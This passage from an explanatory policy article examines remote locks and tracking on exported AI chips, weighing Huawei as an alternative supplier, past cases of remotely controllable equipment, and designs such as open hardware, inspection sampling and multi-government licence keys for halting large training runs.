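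India and Europe have talked more about independence, but have continued to buy American chips. By late 2025, the Indian government's AI programme had assembled about 38,000 AI chips, mostly from Nvidia, for companies and researchers to rent at subsidised prices. India's technology minister promised an Indian-designed chip within a few years. In June 2025, the French AI company Mistral announced a cloud service that would run on 18,000 Nvidia chips and free European customers from relying on American cloud companies.

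These decisions show how much buyers value Nvidia's chips, but all of them came before Nvidia made tracking compulsory for foreign neoclouds. That requirement is only a few days old, so buyers have had little time to respond.

### Could Huawei supply them instead?

Huawei is the most obvious alternative for a buyer that wants to avoid American control. AMD and Google also design powerful AI chips, but both are American companies subject to the same laws. Chips designed in India or Europe are years away from competing for frontier training.

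Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had about 80% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 and less than a third of the peak speed of the chips in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. Huawei can partly compensate by using more chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system linking 384 of them was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but used about four times as much power. A Gulf state with cheap energy might accept the higher power use. Buyers would also have to adapt existing software, since most developers have written theirs for Nvidia's chips.

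Supply is the larger obstacle. The CAIS Action Fund says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese companies wanted an estimated 1.8 million H20s. These counts exaggerate the gap because the H20 is much weaker than Huawei's chips. At 80% of an H100 each, Huawei's 200,000 chips would equal about 160,000 H100s. If an H20 is worth 15% to 30% of an H100, Chinese demand would equal 270,000 to 540,000 H100s, or 1.7 to 3.4 times what Huawei could make.

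The 200,000 figure is also out of date. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. A foreign site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need about 125,000 910Cs, a fifth of that output. But Chinese companies will probably get most of Huawei's chips, because their government has restricted purchases from Nvidia. The industry insider quoted by Yicai expects China to build new computing centres with domestic servers next year, even if this is slower and less profitable.

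Foreign buyers who switch to Huawei's chips also risk violating American export controls. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could be a violation, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert quoted by Yicai Global, expects some Southeast Asian operators to turn to Chinese chips anyway, but says the chips still need time to mature.

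For the next year or two, then, a foreign buyer that rejected American chips would struggle to get enough other chips for frontier training. The industry groups' prediction will become more plausible if Huawei's output keeps growing, because operators replace their chips every few years and can change supplier each time. Buying Chinese chips would not necessarily free them from foreign control, since Beijing could press Huawei to build in locks or trackers too.

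### When buyers learn that equipment can be controlled from abroad

Buyers have found or suspected this kind of control in other products, and their responses have depended on how the supplier used it and how easily they could replace the product.

CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian soldiers had taken nearly $5 million of farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it was moved more than 1,100 km to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the machines had been locked remotely. Geofencing is meant to work the same way on smuggled chips, although the thieves were reportedly looking for experts to bypass the lock. The lock served the dealership's interests, but some American farmers and campaigners, who were already fighting Deere over repair software, saw it as a warning about how much control the company had over its customers' tractors.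 Farmers did not leave Deere in large numbers, and the company reported a record profit in 2023.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. No one has used the shutdown, and TSMC kept buying the machines. It had no other supplier, and like the governments that wanted the feature, it had an interest in keeping the machines from an invader. Buyers of AI chips would be less comfortable with a switch held by Washington, which might use it against them.

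The F-35 dispute is closer to that situation. In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt said an American "kill switch" in the fighter jet was more than a rumour. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that one existed, and Belgium's chief of defence said the plane was not remote-controlled. No one has produced evidence of a switch. But the jets depend on American spare parts, software and mission data, so the United States could gradually ground a foreign fleet by withholding them.

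Portugal's defence minister questioned whether his country should buy the F-35 while American policy was so unpredictable. Canada began a review of its order, and Spain ruled the jet out in August 2025, although it also wanted to spend its defence budget in Europe. The chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee said that he regretted supporting the original purchase, but in October the government decided to add 16 jets to its existing fleet.

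Microsoft, another American supplier, did lose a customer in 2025. After Washington sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft acknowledged that he had been disconnected but said it had not suspended its services to the court as a whole. In October, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German package of open-source programs. Disconnecting one person was enough to prompt the switch because the court could find a workable replacement.

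Chinese equipment has raised the same fears. In 2025, the Oslo public transport company Ruter tested two electric buses in an underground mine, away from outside signals. The Chinese bus, made by Yutong, could receive software updates over the air, and Yutong had remote access to the systems controlling its battery and power supply. The Dutch bus could not receive such updates. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop its bus, but found no sign that it had ever tried. Ruter kept its Chinese buses in service, planned stricter security requirements for future purchases, and pointed out that it could cut the connection by removing the SIM card. Disconnecting an AI chip with an expiring licence would not protect the buyer in the same way, because the licence could not then be renewed.

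Much like an F-35 buyer, a foreign government buying AI chips depends on the supplier for years after the sale and has few equivalent products to choose from. It would probably complain, keep buying, and invest in alternatives. An American order that shut down a foreign site would be a much greater shock than any of these cases, and could make other host states willing to accept slower chips to avoid a similar shutdown.

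### Designs meant to earn trust

Chipmakers could reduce foreign buyers' incentive to switch suppliers by limiting what a lock can do and letting buyers confirm the limits. Publishing the design would help buyers check. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on open-source security components such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which outside experts can already inspect. They warn that openness is not always enough, because the US National Security Agency may have deliberately weakened two encryption standards that anyone could read. They therefore want designers from countries that distrust one another to justify every choice to each other.

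A buyer would also need to know that its chips matched the published design. Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in every 1,000 apart for detailed inspection. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would give a 63% chance of catching at least one:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share inspected)^(number of altered devices)

For 100 altered devices, the chance would be only about 10%. They also propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, mainly to stop an attacker from buying up a batch it had sabotaged. This would also make it harder for the US government to send specially altered chips to one country.

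Published limits on use could matter even more to buyers than an open design. A halt only requires stopping large training runs, and FlexHEG's fallback to basic uses would let a data centre's other customers keep working when such a run was stopped. But Aarne and Petrie concede that this fallback would be very difficult to build into early versions.

They also describe a "ratchet", under which the rules in a chip could only become more permissive. Owners could refuse any update, so they would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would reassure buyers, but Washington could not use it to impose a halt it had not planned when the chips were sold, because nobody could later forbid a type of training that the chips already allowed.

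A sales contract could make the buyer's consent more meaningful by listing the situations in which the authority might refuse a licence, requiring notice, and promising compensation for a mistaken shutdown. In April 2025 Microsoft offered European governments a similar assurance, a binding commitment to fight in court any order to suspend their cloud services. A chipmaker could make the same promise, but it could not guarantee the outcome. The host state would not be a party to an ordinary sales contract, so it could still forbid the operator to comply. An agreement between the US and the host state would address that better, although either could break it.

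### Would a lock with a host-state veto still serve a halt?

Sharing the licensing keys among several governments would give buyers the strongest protection against American abuse. If n governments hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, the number that must refuse in order to stop the chips is:

refusals needed = n − k + 1

Suppose that five governments hold keys, including those of the United States and the host state.

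| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals needed for a halt | Could Washington halt a run alone? | Could the host state keep it going alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 2 | No | No |
| 3 | 3 | No | No |
| 2 | 4 | No | No |
| 1 | 5 | No | Yes |

If all five signatures were required, Washington could disable chips alone, but so could each of the other four governments, so a buyer would have more potential opponents. Aarne and Petrie suggest the opposite for licences, which would need a signature from only one of several major states. Those states would then all have to agree before anyone's chips could be disabled.

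Such a rule would let any host state that held a key veto a halt. The lock would still be useful against an operator or AI company that defied its own government, or against thieves who took the chips abroad. The host could in principle send police to the site instead, but refusing licences would be easier at a large, well-guarded site and would make a secret restart harder. The lock would not help Washington in the cases that worry it most, where the host government has forbidden the operator to obey or taken over the building.

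Requiring three signatures out of five would be a compromise. Washington would need two other governments to refuse with it, and the host would need two others to sign. A halt would depend on whether other countries agreed that the run was dangerous. That would take longer to arrange than an American order, but the host would find it harder to dismiss as bullying. The choice of the other three governments would largely decide the outcome, so it could be difficult to negotiate.

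Another possibility is to let Washington stop large training runs for only 30 days by withholding its signature. After that, the host state's signature alone could restart them. The chips could limit the number of pauses so that Washington could not repeat them indefinitely. A determined host could still finish the model, but both governments would have a month to examine the evidence, and a buyer could calculate its maximum loss in advance.
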